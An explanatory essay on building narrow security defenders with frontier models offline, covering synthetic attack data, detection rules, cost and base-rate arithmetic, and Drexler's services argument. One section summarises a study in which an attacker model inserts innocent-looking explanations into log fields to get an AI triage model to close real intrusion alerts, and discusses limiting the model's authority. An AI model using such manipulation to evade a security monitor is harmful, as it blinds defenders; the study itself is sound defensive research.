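# Using frontier AI models offline to build narrow defenders

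## What it means to build a defender with a model that never runs it

Organisations use frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, to defend computer systems in two ways. The model can assess each input as it arrives, or it can write a smaller tool in advance. Engineers then check and deploy that tool, and the model has no further part in the defence. The second approach has developed mostly in computer security, though companies also build the filters that protect chatbots this way.

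*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Amazon Web Services. In one example, a large language model was given a public description of a flaw in an add-on for Jira, a project-tracking program. The flaw let an outsider read any file on the server. The model wrote a rule that matches a web request if it goes to one particular address inside the add-on and its query contains "../../", which makes the server look outside the folder it should be serving files from. Security engineers review every such rule. A separate matching component then applies the approved rules to incoming events and tags those that match.

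The language model in this example is the generator, a general model that builds the defender before deployment and does not run during it. The artifact is what the generator produces, in this case the rule. Run time is the period in which the defender handles live inputs. A narrow defender is an artifact deployed to do one defensive job, such as flagging one kind of attack.

The same design already has a formal definition outside security. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for business software in *Compiled AI*: the model runs once, to write the code, rather than at every transaction; ordinary code, without calls to a model, decides which step comes next; and every artifact passes security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before deployment. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), which concerns data analysis, instead emphasizes a one-way boundary that keeps the data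 itself away from the model. A defender needs both properties, because its makers want something fixed that they can test and want to keep the general model out of reach of whatever an attacker types.

### What the generator leaves behind

The artifact usually takes one of three forms, and they differ a good deal in how much a person can learn by reading them.

A classifier is a trained model that gives an input a score or a label, here "attack" or "harmless". The generator supplies the training data. In *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini write 20,000 command lines, half of them malicious. They used these to train a small model that looks at short sequences of words. Only the small model goes into service. It consists of numerical weights, so engineers learn what it does mainly by testing it.

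A detection rule is a readable pattern that flags any input matching it. Security teams write these rules in standard formats, such as YARA for files and text and Suricata for network traffic. The Jira rule is about a dozen short lines, and an engineer can see from them what it catches and what it misses. It lets through a request to any other address, even if the request is malicious.

Proved code comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof that it meets its specification, a formal statement of what it must do. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which a person writes only the specification, a language model writes the code and the proofs, and other tools verify them. The programmer almost never needs to read the code and can have the model regenerate it at any time. The specification still needs careful reading, because the proof covers only what the specification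 states.

Code has advantages even without a proof. *Metadata-Driven AI* points out that an analyst can read, test and correct it, and that once validated it runs deterministically, giving the same output for the same input. Any remaining error is then a programming error that someone can find and fix. This is less reassuring for a defender than for a data-analysis script, because an attacker may find the error first, and the same input will trigger it every time.

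### Where the boundary blurs

We can test whether a model "never operates" a defender by switching the model off. If the defender still gives the same verdicts, the design fits the definition. Real systems pass this test to varying degrees.

Many security teams have a model review the cases that a cheaper filter has flagged. Google Cloud says its Triage and Investigation agent autonomously investigates alerts, gathers evidence and gives verdicts with explanations. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, and Google says human analysts stay in control of critical, high-impact actions. Even if the filter that raised the alert is a good narrow defender, the whole system is not one, because a general model reads material that an attacker may have written, and its verdict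 can help close the case.

*Compiled AI* contains a subtler exception. On 400 function-calling tasks, where a program must pick the right function and fill in its parameters, the generated code completed 96% with no model at run time. On 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, the code called a language model to extract individual fields in a format the designers had fixed in advance. Trooskens and colleagues still count this as compiled. That standard seems too loose for a defender, because the call passes live input to a general model. The fixed format restricts the form of the answer but not what can influence it.

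Some deployed classifiers are themselves small language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot filter at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, built on the open Qwen3 model. It has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while frontier models commonly have hundreds of billions or more, and it returns a label, a risk category and a written justification. Anthropic makes some of its chatbot filters by fine-tuning Claude Haiku, one of its smaller models (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Such a filter is a narrow defender if the surrounding software uses only its label and gives it no means of acting. It is a less clear case than the Jira rule, though, because it starts out with general abilities and nobody can confirm by reading it that those abilities are gone.

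The Sangfor filter's frequent retraining also blurs the boundary between building a defender and running it. The filter is frozen between updates, while a monitoring system watches live traffic for failures. Once staff confirm a failure, several general models, including GPT-5, write about 4,000 new training examples. A retrained filter returns to service 16 to 24 hours after the threat appears, with about two hours of human effort. Using the generator again is called regeneration, and every maintained defender needs some of it. At this pace, however, the generator can model new examples on groups of real conversations. Attackers' messages then reach it about a day later, and an attacker who knew this could try to influence the next version of the filter.

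### Drexler's separation of development from services

The reasoning behind the design predates the models that made it practical. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task and developing new systems is one of those tasks. He was arguing against a picture then common in AI safety, in which advanced AI is a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

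In this scheme, developing a product is separate from delivering its service. A translation system, for example, does not need to contain the systems used to build it. Developers can use far more data and computing power to build it than it will ever use in operation. A stable product made for one purpose is also well suited to extensive testing before deployment, which Drexler thought was perhaps the most important advantage.

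The safety argument rests on two kinds of limit, neither of which depends on anyone understanding the product's inner workings. First, a system's outputs cannot contain information that was absent from its inputs in both training and use, unless the system can infer it. Drexler's example is that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Second, abilities that a task does not need take substantial resources to build and run, so a developer who optimises hard for the task and for efficiency will remove them. An efficient translation system, for example, will never plan a vehicle's route.

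A defender with fixed inputs and outputs can do less harm than a general agent. The Jira rule either matches a request or doesn't, so it can do harm only by flagging an innocent request or missing a hostile one. A general agent in the same role could make both mistakes, and could also do anything else its tools allow, including things an attacker has persuaded it to do through text it reads.

Drexler applied the argument to builders that nobody fully trusts. He argued that people could benefit from powerful, poorly understood systems without setting them to work on tasks in the world, contrary to what the usual fear assumed. Such systems could instead compete to produce compact successors, and the pressure for compactness would strip out knowledge the successors did not need. He also imagined AI systems designing defences in contests between attacking and defending teams, and pointed out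 that operating systems with mathematically provable security guarantees already existed.

Drexler did not present any of this as a full solution. The report said there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and it included a section on the "ample risks" of the services model, from malicious users to agent-like behaviour that might emerge when many services interact. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything Drexler had anticipated in the report. That divergence matters for narrow defenders because developers now often make a specialist by adapting a generalist, and adaptation does not guarantee that unneeded abilities are removed. The argument that such abilities disappear is strong for a model that weighs sequences of words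 in a command line, but weaker for a filter that began as a general language model.

### Counting errors when attacks are rare

A defender that has little room to do harm is not necessarily good at its job. Three measures describe how well it performs. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. When attacks are rare, a defender can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, which is easy to miss.

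Suppose a company's systems produce 1,000,000 events in a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches all 10, so its recall is 100%, and its false positive rate is 0.1%. But 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless events is about 1,000 false alarms. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, is therefore about 10 ÷ 1,010, or 1%.

In general, if *b* is the share of events that are attacks (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

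precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Recall is already perfect in the example, so the only way to raise precision is to lower *f*. For half its alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than one harmless event in 100,000. The formula also shows why laboratory results can mislead. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99.9%.

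In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked this out for a small computer site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. With perfect recall, a false positive rate of 0.1% gave a precision of around 2%. Lowering the rate to 0.001% raised precision to 66%, or to 58% with a more realistic recall of 70%. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before it was wrong half the time.

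Google's logs often reach 250 billion events a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 250 million false alarms daily. Momeni and colleagues considered large language models impractical for scoring events at that volume, and even their small classifier scores only the events that a deliberately loose rule selects first. For reverse shells, an attack in which the victim's machine connects out to the attacker and hands over control, the rule selects about 70,000 events a day. The classifier reduces these to about five, and after the system merges duplicates, analysts receive roughly one ticket every two days.

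At Amazon, Garg and colleagues also prioritize precision over recall, because a false positive would mark an ordinary user as a bad actor. This choice lets more attacks through, and those are harder to notice than false alarms because no one receives a ticket for them.

### Two open questions

Some harmless inputs closely resemble attacks. Momeni and colleagues give the example of two commands that open a network connection through the same system path. One gives whoever is at the other end control of the machine, while the other only checks whether a port is open. A frontier model can explain the difference, but the deployed classifier has only the weights it learned from the generator's examples. How much of the general model's reasoning carries over therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of defender.

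Some risk remains even when the general model stays out of operation. Someone still has to let it write attacks, keep those attacks secure, and decide whether to trust the defender it builds. Once deployed, the defender stays the same until its next update, while attackers can change their methods within hours.

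## Deciding whether to deploy the model or only what it makes

A defending team can deploy the general model to judge live events, deploy only the artifact the model made, or have the artifact read every event and pass a small remainder to the model. A fixed artifact can fall behind its attackers, which gives the team some reason to have the model judge events live.

The choice depends mainly on how many events there are, how long a verdict can take, whether attackers write any of the text the model would read, whether anyone can specify the job in advance, and how fast the attacks change. The number of events is the easiest factor to assess because it only takes multiplication.

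### Volume, cost and delay

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, at $0.10 per million tokens of input. For Google's 250 billion events a day, at 100 tokens each, the cost of reading everything is

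250 billion × 100 tokens = 25 trillion tokens a day,

25 trillion ÷ 1 million × $0.10 = $2.5 million a day.

That comes to more than $900 million a year for input alone. Output costs $0.40 per million tokens, so a five-token verdict on each event would add $500,000 a day. A stronger model would be far too expensive. Gemini 4 Argon, priced at $4 per million input tokens since December 1, 2026, would cost $100 million a day.

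A loose filter greatly reduces the cost. Momeni and colleagues' reverse-shell filter leaves about 70,000 events a day, or 7 million tokens, which the cheap model could read for $0.70. A useful verdict takes more than the 100 tokens in each event, since the model also needs instructions and background. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured costs of $0.0008 to $0.009 per alert, depending on the model, in a simulation of attack detection at a large technology company. At those prices, 70,000 verdicts would cost between $56 and $630 a day, which is still trivial for a company with logs of that size.

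Cost therefore justifies an artifact only at the first stage. At later stages, the general model can even be cheaper. Canale compared the cost of two simulated days of triage (deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's attention), which was about $2 with Gemini 4 and about $190 with a small specialised model on a reserved graphics processor. The processor sat idle most of the time because there were only 80 alerts a day to judge.

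Canale's model calls took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds, while matching an event against a fixed pattern took about a millionth of a second. A filter that must block a web request before the server answers cannot wait for the model. But a few seconds make no difference to an alert that will sit in an analyst's queue, and Canale's calls held up only the alert under review. Neither cost nor speed is therefore a reason to keep the model away from that queue.

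### When attackers write what the model reads

The main reason to deploy only what the model makes is that an attacker can use text to change what a deployed model does, which is called prompt injection. It resembles SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token from all the text before it and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

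David C thinks the risk may never go away entirely. The article recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, regardless of the model's output, and suggests that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. It also repeats a rule of thumb that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This rule is severe for alert triage, because it means that a model that has read an intruder's text should not be allowed to close the alert about the intrusion, since the intruder has no right to close it.

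Canale's study, published in November 2026, gives some idea of how serious the problem is. It simulates a company with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day, based on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them. Detectors pick up weak signals, such as a login from a new device, and a scoring step combines those for each person, device or service into a risk score. A high enough score raises an alert, which goes to a language model with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the employee's role and usual hours. The model is instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. If it answers "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the alert closes and no analyst sees it.

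For the manipulation test, Canale selected 46 attacks that leave text chosen by the attacker in the logs. The triage model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, closed 19 of them without any manipulation. For the other 27, a second model played the attacker. It could add text to the fields an attacker would control and try again after seeing only the verdict. It got 22% of these cases closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Including the first 19, the triage model closed 34 of the 46 attacks, or about three-quarters.

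Adding a fixed policy, written in ordinary code, reduced the 56% to 30%. The policy let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9.

The text that worked gave plausible, innocent explanations for the activity, like those engineers leave in logs every day, and contained no instructions to the model. In a separate test, fixed phrases telling the model to clear the alert had almost no effect. The usual precaution of telling a model to treat its input as data helps little here, because explanations are data, and a triage model that ignored them all would be much less useful.

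A better model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without manipulation, and the attacker got 17% of the other 24 closed on its first attempt and no more in the next three. Against Flash-Lite, the attacker had reached 37% by its fourth attempt. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because a real intruder rarely sees the verdict and has to guess it from whether anyone reacts. Most attempts also led the model to call the case malicious, so repeated attempts would attract attention. However, the attacker was a small, cheap model with few tries.

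A fixed rule cannot take an explanation into account, so to get past it an attacker has to change the attack until the rule no longer matches. Simple artifacts have this advantage, but not every narrow defender does. Canale also trained a language model with 4 billion parameters only for triage and replayed the 46 attacks against it. The model wrongly closed 28% of them without added text, and 36% to 40% of the trials that included text the attacker had written for the two Gemini models. A small language model costs less to run than the general model it replaces, but attackers can still influence it.

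### What a model adds at run time

Whether an action is suspicious often depends on facts outside the event. A production login at 3 a.m. is normal for an engineer on call but alarming for someone in sales. A model can weigh such facts without anyone writing a rule for each combination. In Canale's simulation, removing the information about roles, working hours and on-call duty lowered the share of all attacks that still had an open alert after Flash-Lite's triage from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms.

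In a two-day run of the same simulation without manipulation, Gemini 4 as the triage model cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day. But it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. Flash-Lite removed 17 of the 39. In this design the triage model could only remove alerts, so it could not find attacks the detectors had missed.

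Canale got much better results by limiting the model's authority. In the revised pipeline, alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more and certain rare, severe signals go straight to analysts. The model may close other alerts only when its stated confidence is high. The detectors share risk between linked accounts and devices, so one attack usually raises several alerts. Across three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The model's verdict made no difference for 102 of these. Gemini 4 lost none of the remaining 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. An adaptive attacker targeted seven of those attacks and got an alert closed twice, but another alert survived each time.

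Seven cases are too few to show that the design is safe, and in three new simulated periods Gemini 4 lost four attacks. The simulation also has far more attacks than a real company of 200 people would face, and its logs are unusually complete. The comparison still supports David C's advice, because most of the protection came from ordinary code around the model.

A specialised model could do much of the same job. In the same pipeline, one version of the 4-billion-parameter model also lost none of the 25 attacks, with 10.2 false alarms a day against Gemini 4's 5.8. On this evidence, keeping the general model at the end of the pipeline saves analysts four or five false alarms a day. That may be worthwhile, but it is a small benefit for letting a general model read an attacker's text. However, the small model's result depended heavily on training, and another version trained for half as long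 lost 15 of the 25 attacks.

A model that can investigate might contribute more than one that only reads a prepared summary. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, search tools and 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. Under each of five common ways of organising the work, the model missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. It often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. The researchers then split the work among three instances of the model. One proposed a verdict, another challenged it from the evidence alone, and a third decided, with a higher standard of proof for dismissing an alert. This version missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took about 12.7 seconds.

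That is a large improvement over the other designs, but weak evidence that the job needs a model. Two existing detection rules, both for web server errors, had raised 220 of the sample's 225 attack alerts and none of its 1,022 harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated every alert from those two would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known in advance that such a rule would work, and the same errors are often harmless on other networks. The three-part design also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with more varied attacks, which is better evidence for the design. Tsegai and colleagues did not test whether attackers could manipulate the model.

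### Jobs nobody can specify in advance

Some jobs are easy to specify, such as catching requests that exploit a published flaw like the one in the Jira add-on. Others depend on unwritten judgements or on harms nobody has seen yet. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model for the second kind of job. It reads a written content policy with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends this approach where harms are new or changing, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, examples are scarce, or delay matters little.

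OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the reasoning model. A generator can write that many, so a shortage of examples is now a weaker reason to use a reasoning model at run time, provided the synthetic examples are good enough. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a reasoning model then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

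In this arrangement, the model can deal with an unforeseen case only if the first stage passes it on. Canale's full pipeline, with Gemini 4 at the end, detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The detectors raised no alert for most of the missed attacks, so those attacks never reached the model. Canale's malware classifier also did worse on families that appeared after its training. Fast-changing attacks are therefore a reason to have the first stage pass on more cases and to update it often, as well as to consider putting a model behind it.

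The table below matches common situations to the three options.

| Situation | Option | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The defender must read every event in a very large log, or block an input within milliseconds | Artifact alone, at least at the first stage | A general model costs too much or takes too long |
| The attack is known and engineers can describe it precisely | Artifact alone | They can test it in advance, and a model adds little |
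| Attackers write much of the text, and a wrong "harmless" verdict would go unnoticed | Artifact alone, with people reviewing what it flags | An attacker could talk a model round |
| A filter leaves a manageable number of cases that depend on context | Artifact first, model behind it | The model removes false alarms, while a fixed policy sends high-risk cases to people |
| Volume is low, the harm is new, and a mistaken verdict does little damage | Model alone, until the team can build an artifact | Nobody can yet specify the job or supply good examples |

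## Generating attack data and training a detector on it

In Google's reverse-shell detector, the general model writes the training data and has no further role. Momeni and colleagues built the detector this way because hand-tuned rules break easily and a classifier needs many labelled attacks, which are scarce in security.

They show how a rule can break, using the example of a system path that appears in both a reverse shell and a harmless port check. An engineer who compares the two commands might notice that only the attack contains the characters ">&", which redirect output, and change the rule to require them. This removes the false alarm, but the rule then misses any reverse shell that makes the same connection with different redirection symbols. A classifier can weigh many such clues at once if it has enough examples of attacks and harmless commands to learn from.

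### Planning the examples

The examples come from Simula, a Google system that calls a general model many times in a fixed sequence to build a dataset. It isn't specific to computer security. *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world* (Davidson and Harkous, 2026) reports that Google also uses it to make data for Gemini's safety classifiers, scam-call detection on Android phones, and spam filtering in Google Messages.

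Simula can start without any real examples. A security analyst gives it a plan, either by editing one a model proposed or by writing it directly, as the analysts did for the published experiments. The plan begins with strategies, each of which sets the purpose of one part of the dataset. The reverse-shell plan had one strategy for commands that open a reverse shell and another for commands that don't. The guidance for both was that commands should be realistic and between 10 and 200 characters long.

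Each strategy then needs a taxonomy, a tree of categories that divides the subject into smaller and smaller parts. For the malicious strategy, the analyst wrote a single instruction asking for the different ways to establish a reverse shell, including the program used and the features it exploits. The model built the tree one level at a time:

1. It proposed subcategories several times over, because repeated attempts turn up unusual cases that a single answer would leave out.
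2. In a separate call, the model acted as a critic and corrected the combined list. In one example the list of programs included Bash, Netcat and Python, and the critic pointed out that awk and xterm were missing.
3. Before starting the next level, the model wrote a short plan so that it would divide every branch in the same way, here by shell feature or programming module.

The harmless strategy had its own tree, made up of ordinary administration, networking and scripting tasks.

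A model asked repeatedly for "a reverse shell" tends to return the common ones, and drawing from every branch of the tree brings in rare ones too. But if a branch is missing, the training data may lack a whole family of attacks. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk by comparing Simula's trees with six made by experts, on subjects such as online harms, logical fallacies and minerals. Simula's trees contained about three-quarters of the experts' categories on average, while trees the model wrote without the proposing and criticising steps contained about half. On the three less clear-cut subjects, Simula also added many sensible categories that the experts had left out.

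None of the six subjects was an attack technique, and a model from the same family judged which categories matched. Still, missing a quarter of the experts' categories is a large gap. An engineer can read a tree of reverse-shell techniques far more quickly than 10,000 commands, so the tree is a good place for a person to check the work.

### Writing and checking each example

Once the trees are ready, Simula produces the examples one by one without human help. It picks a strategy and a leaf (the end of a branch), such as malicious commands that use the network features of the Perl programming language. The model then writes several scenarios for that leaf. One might be a plain one-line command, another might connect through port 8443 to resemble ordinary encrypted web browsing, and a third might add a scheduled task that reconnects later. Simula chooses one scenario at random and turns it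 into the final prompt.

The scenarios keep the dataset varied when Simula returns to the same leaf many times. Davidson and colleagues found that prompts written independently for one leaf become more and more alike, so Simula has the model write several together and selects from them.

The model responds to the final prompt with a command, a label with a score, and a short reason for the label. The networking utility socat, for example, appears in both malicious and harmless commands. In a malicious example, it connects to an outside address and attaches a command shell to the connection. In a harmless one, it listens on a port and prints whatever arrives. The harmless example is a hard negative, meaning that it closely resembles an attack. The classifier needs many hard negatives, or it will learn to treat every use of socat as suspicious.

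In Simula, a critic then answers two separate questions about the example: is the command a plausible and valid example of its label, and is it *not* a plausible and valid example of its label? The example stays only if the critic answers yes to the first and no to the second. Language models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, but a critic that simply agreed would answer yes both times, and the example would be removed.

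How much this helps depends on the critic's own errors. If the generator labels a share *m* of its examples correctly, and the critic accepts correct examples with probability *p* and incorrect ones with probability *q*, then

share of kept examples that are correct = *m* × *p* ÷ (*m* × *p* + (1 − *m*) × *q*).

With *m* = 90%, *p* = 95% and *q* = 50%, the share rises from 90% to about 94%. If *q* equals *p*, the critic discards examples without raising the share. This is a real risk when the same model generates and checks the examples, because a misunderstanding that produces a wrong label can also lead the model to accept it.

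A model that checks its own answers can miss most of its mistakes. Davidson and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 624 high-school exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, all in English, and then criticise its own answers. It accepted 578, of which 94% were correct, and rejected 46, of which 52% were correct. It caught only about 22 of some 57 wrong answers and rejected about 24 right ones. Accuracy rose from roughly 91% across all answers to 94% among those it accepted.

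The critic's rejection rate is a useful sign of whether the generator knows the subject. The critic rejected 2% of the practice questions Simula made about cyber threats, but 61% of those it made for a law exam on which Gemini scored only 57%. Simula can also make any chosen fraction of a dataset harder. Harder examples improved results in grade-school mathematics and on the cyber-threat questions, but in law, adding more examples helped only if they were the easier ones. Hard negatives are therefore worth generating only if the generator can label them correctly.

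For reverse shells, Momeni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless commands in about 20 minutes. They made datasets of the same size for two other detectors. One looks for hacking tools and has to distinguish, for instance, the password cracker Hydra from an unrelated configuration program with the same name. The other looks for "living off the land", in which an intruder misuses programs that are already installed.

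The generator is now an old model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes a December 1 notice from Google about upcoming deprecations and automatic routing that affect the Gemini 2.5 models. A classifier already trained on the generator's output will keep working, but a team might not be able to produce the same data again.

### From the log to an analyst's ticket

At run time, a deliberately loose YARA rule first screens each event. A sample version flags any command that contains "connect" or "bind" together with the name of one of two Python modules, or a network path together with the letters "sh". An ordinary language model can write such a rule during initial setup. The rule needs little tuning because false alarms at this stage do almost no harm, but an attack it misses never reaches the classifier.

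The classifier splits the command into words and symbols and replaces internet addresses and other numbers with placeholders. It then counts short sequences of these pieces and feeds the counts into a small neural network, which returns a score. Events that score above a threshold go to a system that merges duplicates, adds background information and opens a ticket for an analyst.

The threshold depends on how many tickets the analysts can handle. An engineer chooses an average number of tickets per day when setting up the system. A program then looks for the threshold that classifies the labelled examples best while producing about that many tickets on past logs, and it does this again whenever the classifier is retrained. A team with fewer analysts therefore needs a higher threshold, which means lower recall from the same classifier.

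The average daily volume at each stage was:

| Stage | Reverse shells | Hacking tools | Living off the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw events | 250 billion | 250 billion | 6 billion |
| Passed by the loose rule | 70,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Passed by the classifier | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tickets after merging | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The three detectors together open about six tickets a week. For reverse shells, the rule passes one event in about 3.6 million, and the classifier passes one in 14,000 of those. These figures don't measure how many attacks the rule discarded.

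In *Robust Large-Scale Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells via Data Synthesis*, Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues trained detectors for reverse shells on a network of about 50,000 Linux machines. An expert wrote 34 attack templates with blanks for details such as the address, port and shell, and a program filled the blanks to make hundreds of thousands of commands. The harmless half of the data came from the network's logs. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the best detectors caught about 60% of test attacks made from templates kept out of training. Detectors built without the generated variants caught a few percent at most.

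One false alarm per million events means about 12 a day on that network, which produces 12 million events daily. On Google's logs it would mean 250,000 a day. The study also shows that a team can make synthetic attack data without a language model if an expert can list the main forms of the attack. Simula saves much of that expert's time, but its harmless examples are also synthetic, whereas the study used real harmless commands.

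### Results on a year of tickets

To test the reverse-shell classifier, Momeni and colleagues collected a year of investigation tickets and verified the label on each case. The test set contained confirmed incidents and hard negatives. They scored each version of the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that stays low if either is low. A detector with 90% recall and 50% precision scores 0.64, less than the plain average of 0.70.

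For comparison, an expert had spent several days assembling a training set by hand from web searches, threat reports and logs. The best scores were:

| Training data | Attacks | Harmless examples | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic | 500 | 500 | 0.93 |
| Synthetic | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| Made by hand | 70 | 3,500 | 0.88 |

The synthetic data produced a better classifier because there was more of it. With 50 synthetic attacks, the classifier did worse than with the expert's 70, although the expert's set also had far more harmless examples. With 500 synthetic attacks, it did better. The next 19,000 examples raised the score by only 0.02, but that was still worth a few minutes of computing.

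Other tasks need more data. When Davidson and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to sort published software flaws into standard categories, its accuracy kept rising until about 128,000 examples. By then it had risen from 40% to 65%. The Gemini model that generated the data scored 70%.

The 0.95 is probably higher than the classifier would achieve in service. It is the score at the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, while the live threshold also has to keep tickets within budget. The larger problem is that every attack in the test came from a ticket. A reverse shell that never led to a ticket isn't in the test set, so missing it doesn't lower the score. The recall therefore covers only attacks that Google had already noticed, and the experiment cannot show how many others there were.

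The test at least uses real commands, so its result is much stronger evidence than a score on additional synthetic data, where a classifier can do well by learning patterns specific to the generator.

### Why counting words was enough

The classifier that counts short word sequences did as well on all three detection tasks as two more complex classifiers that use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and similar texts get similar numbers. One of the two classifiers uses RETSim, which was designed to find near-duplicate text. The other uses CmdCaliper, which was designed to recognise commands that look different but mean similar things, an ability that seems well suited to detection.

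Momeni and colleagues explain the result with two commands. One is a short reverse shell, and the other is a long command that starts a new container (a self-contained environment for running software) and ends with almost the same text. A word-sequence model finds the reverse-shell text in both. Most of the embedding models they tried put the two commands in different classes, because that text was only a small part of the longer command. The researchers suggest that splitting long commands into pieces might solve this.

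Their second explanation is that large pretrained models need more training data than they had. The other reverse-shell study gives some reason to doubt this. Trizna and colleagues trained on 533,014 commands, more than 25 times as many, and their best detectors still looked only at which words each command contained.

A model that relies on particular fragments takes little compute to run, but it gives attackers specific fragments to avoid. Trizna and colleagues found that attackers could evade unprotected detectors by altering their commands, even without seeing any verdicts. Google's test used past incidents, and nobody rewrote those attacks to get past the new classifier. The scores therefore don't measure how well the classifier detects attackers who study it.

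### Learning from the analysts

After deployment, each ticket an analyst closes supplies a labelled command, and the system retrains the classifier on these commands together with the original synthetic set. A new label starts with the same weight as the synthetic data, and its weight falls to zero over 180 days so that the classifier keeps up with changes in the company's software. Because analysts see far more harmless commands than attacks, the system also adjusts the weights so that the two classes count equally in total.

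Momeni and colleagues compared this arrangement, in which the classifier was retrained daily, with a classifier that they trained only once. Both started from the same data. After the daily version had collected labels for 180 days, the researchers ran both on a year of distinct commands from Google's logs.

| | Fixed classifier | Retrained daily |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 43 | 53 |
| False positives | 107 | 30 |
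| Precision | 29% | 64% |

The retrained classifier found every attack the fixed one found, plus ten more. It avoided 86 of the fixed classifier's false positives and added nine new ones. A likely reason is that the generator had never been exposed to Google's own scripts and tools, while the analysts' labels came directly from them.

The fixed classifier's precision of 29% is far below the precision in the earlier test, which must have been at least 90% to give an F1 of 0.95. The thresholds differed, and the training data may have too. The year of logs also contained far more harmless commands per attack than the ticket collection did, which alone can sharply reduce precision.

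Ten extra attacks is a small number, and the total of 53 includes only attacks that at least one of the two classifiers found. Retraining cannot correct for attacks that both miss, because analysts label only tickets, and only high-scoring events become tickets. Google's system sends analysts the highest-scoring events, rather than the borderline cases that many systems ask people to label, on the grounds that attacks are so rare that even obvious ones still teach the classifier something. This saves analysts' time but produces few labels for the kinds of attacks the classifier misses. Some labels are also wrong, for example when an analyst escalates a ticket for a reason unrelated to the command that triggered it.

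The live record is consistent with the experiment. From September 2023 to May 2025, precision over the latest 100 tickets generally rose for the reverse-shell detector, the hacking-tool detector and two others that Google has not described. Gemini 2.5 Flash came out only in 2025, so most of that improvement is evidence for learning from analysts, not for the synthetic data.

Unlike the updates at Sangfor, daily retraining doesn't involve the general model. An attacker would have to mislead an analyst to affect the next version of Google's classifier. However, a new kind of reverse shell enters the training data only if the current system happens to catch one or someone prompts the generator again to produce it.

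## Checking that synthetic attacks stand for real ones

Momeni and colleagues could test Google's reverse-shell classifier on a year of real tickets, and found that training on synthetic data had worked well. Many teams that generate synthetic attacks have too few real ones to run such a test. If they test on more synthetic data instead, a detector can score almost perfectly and still fail once deployed.

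### A detector that did not transfer

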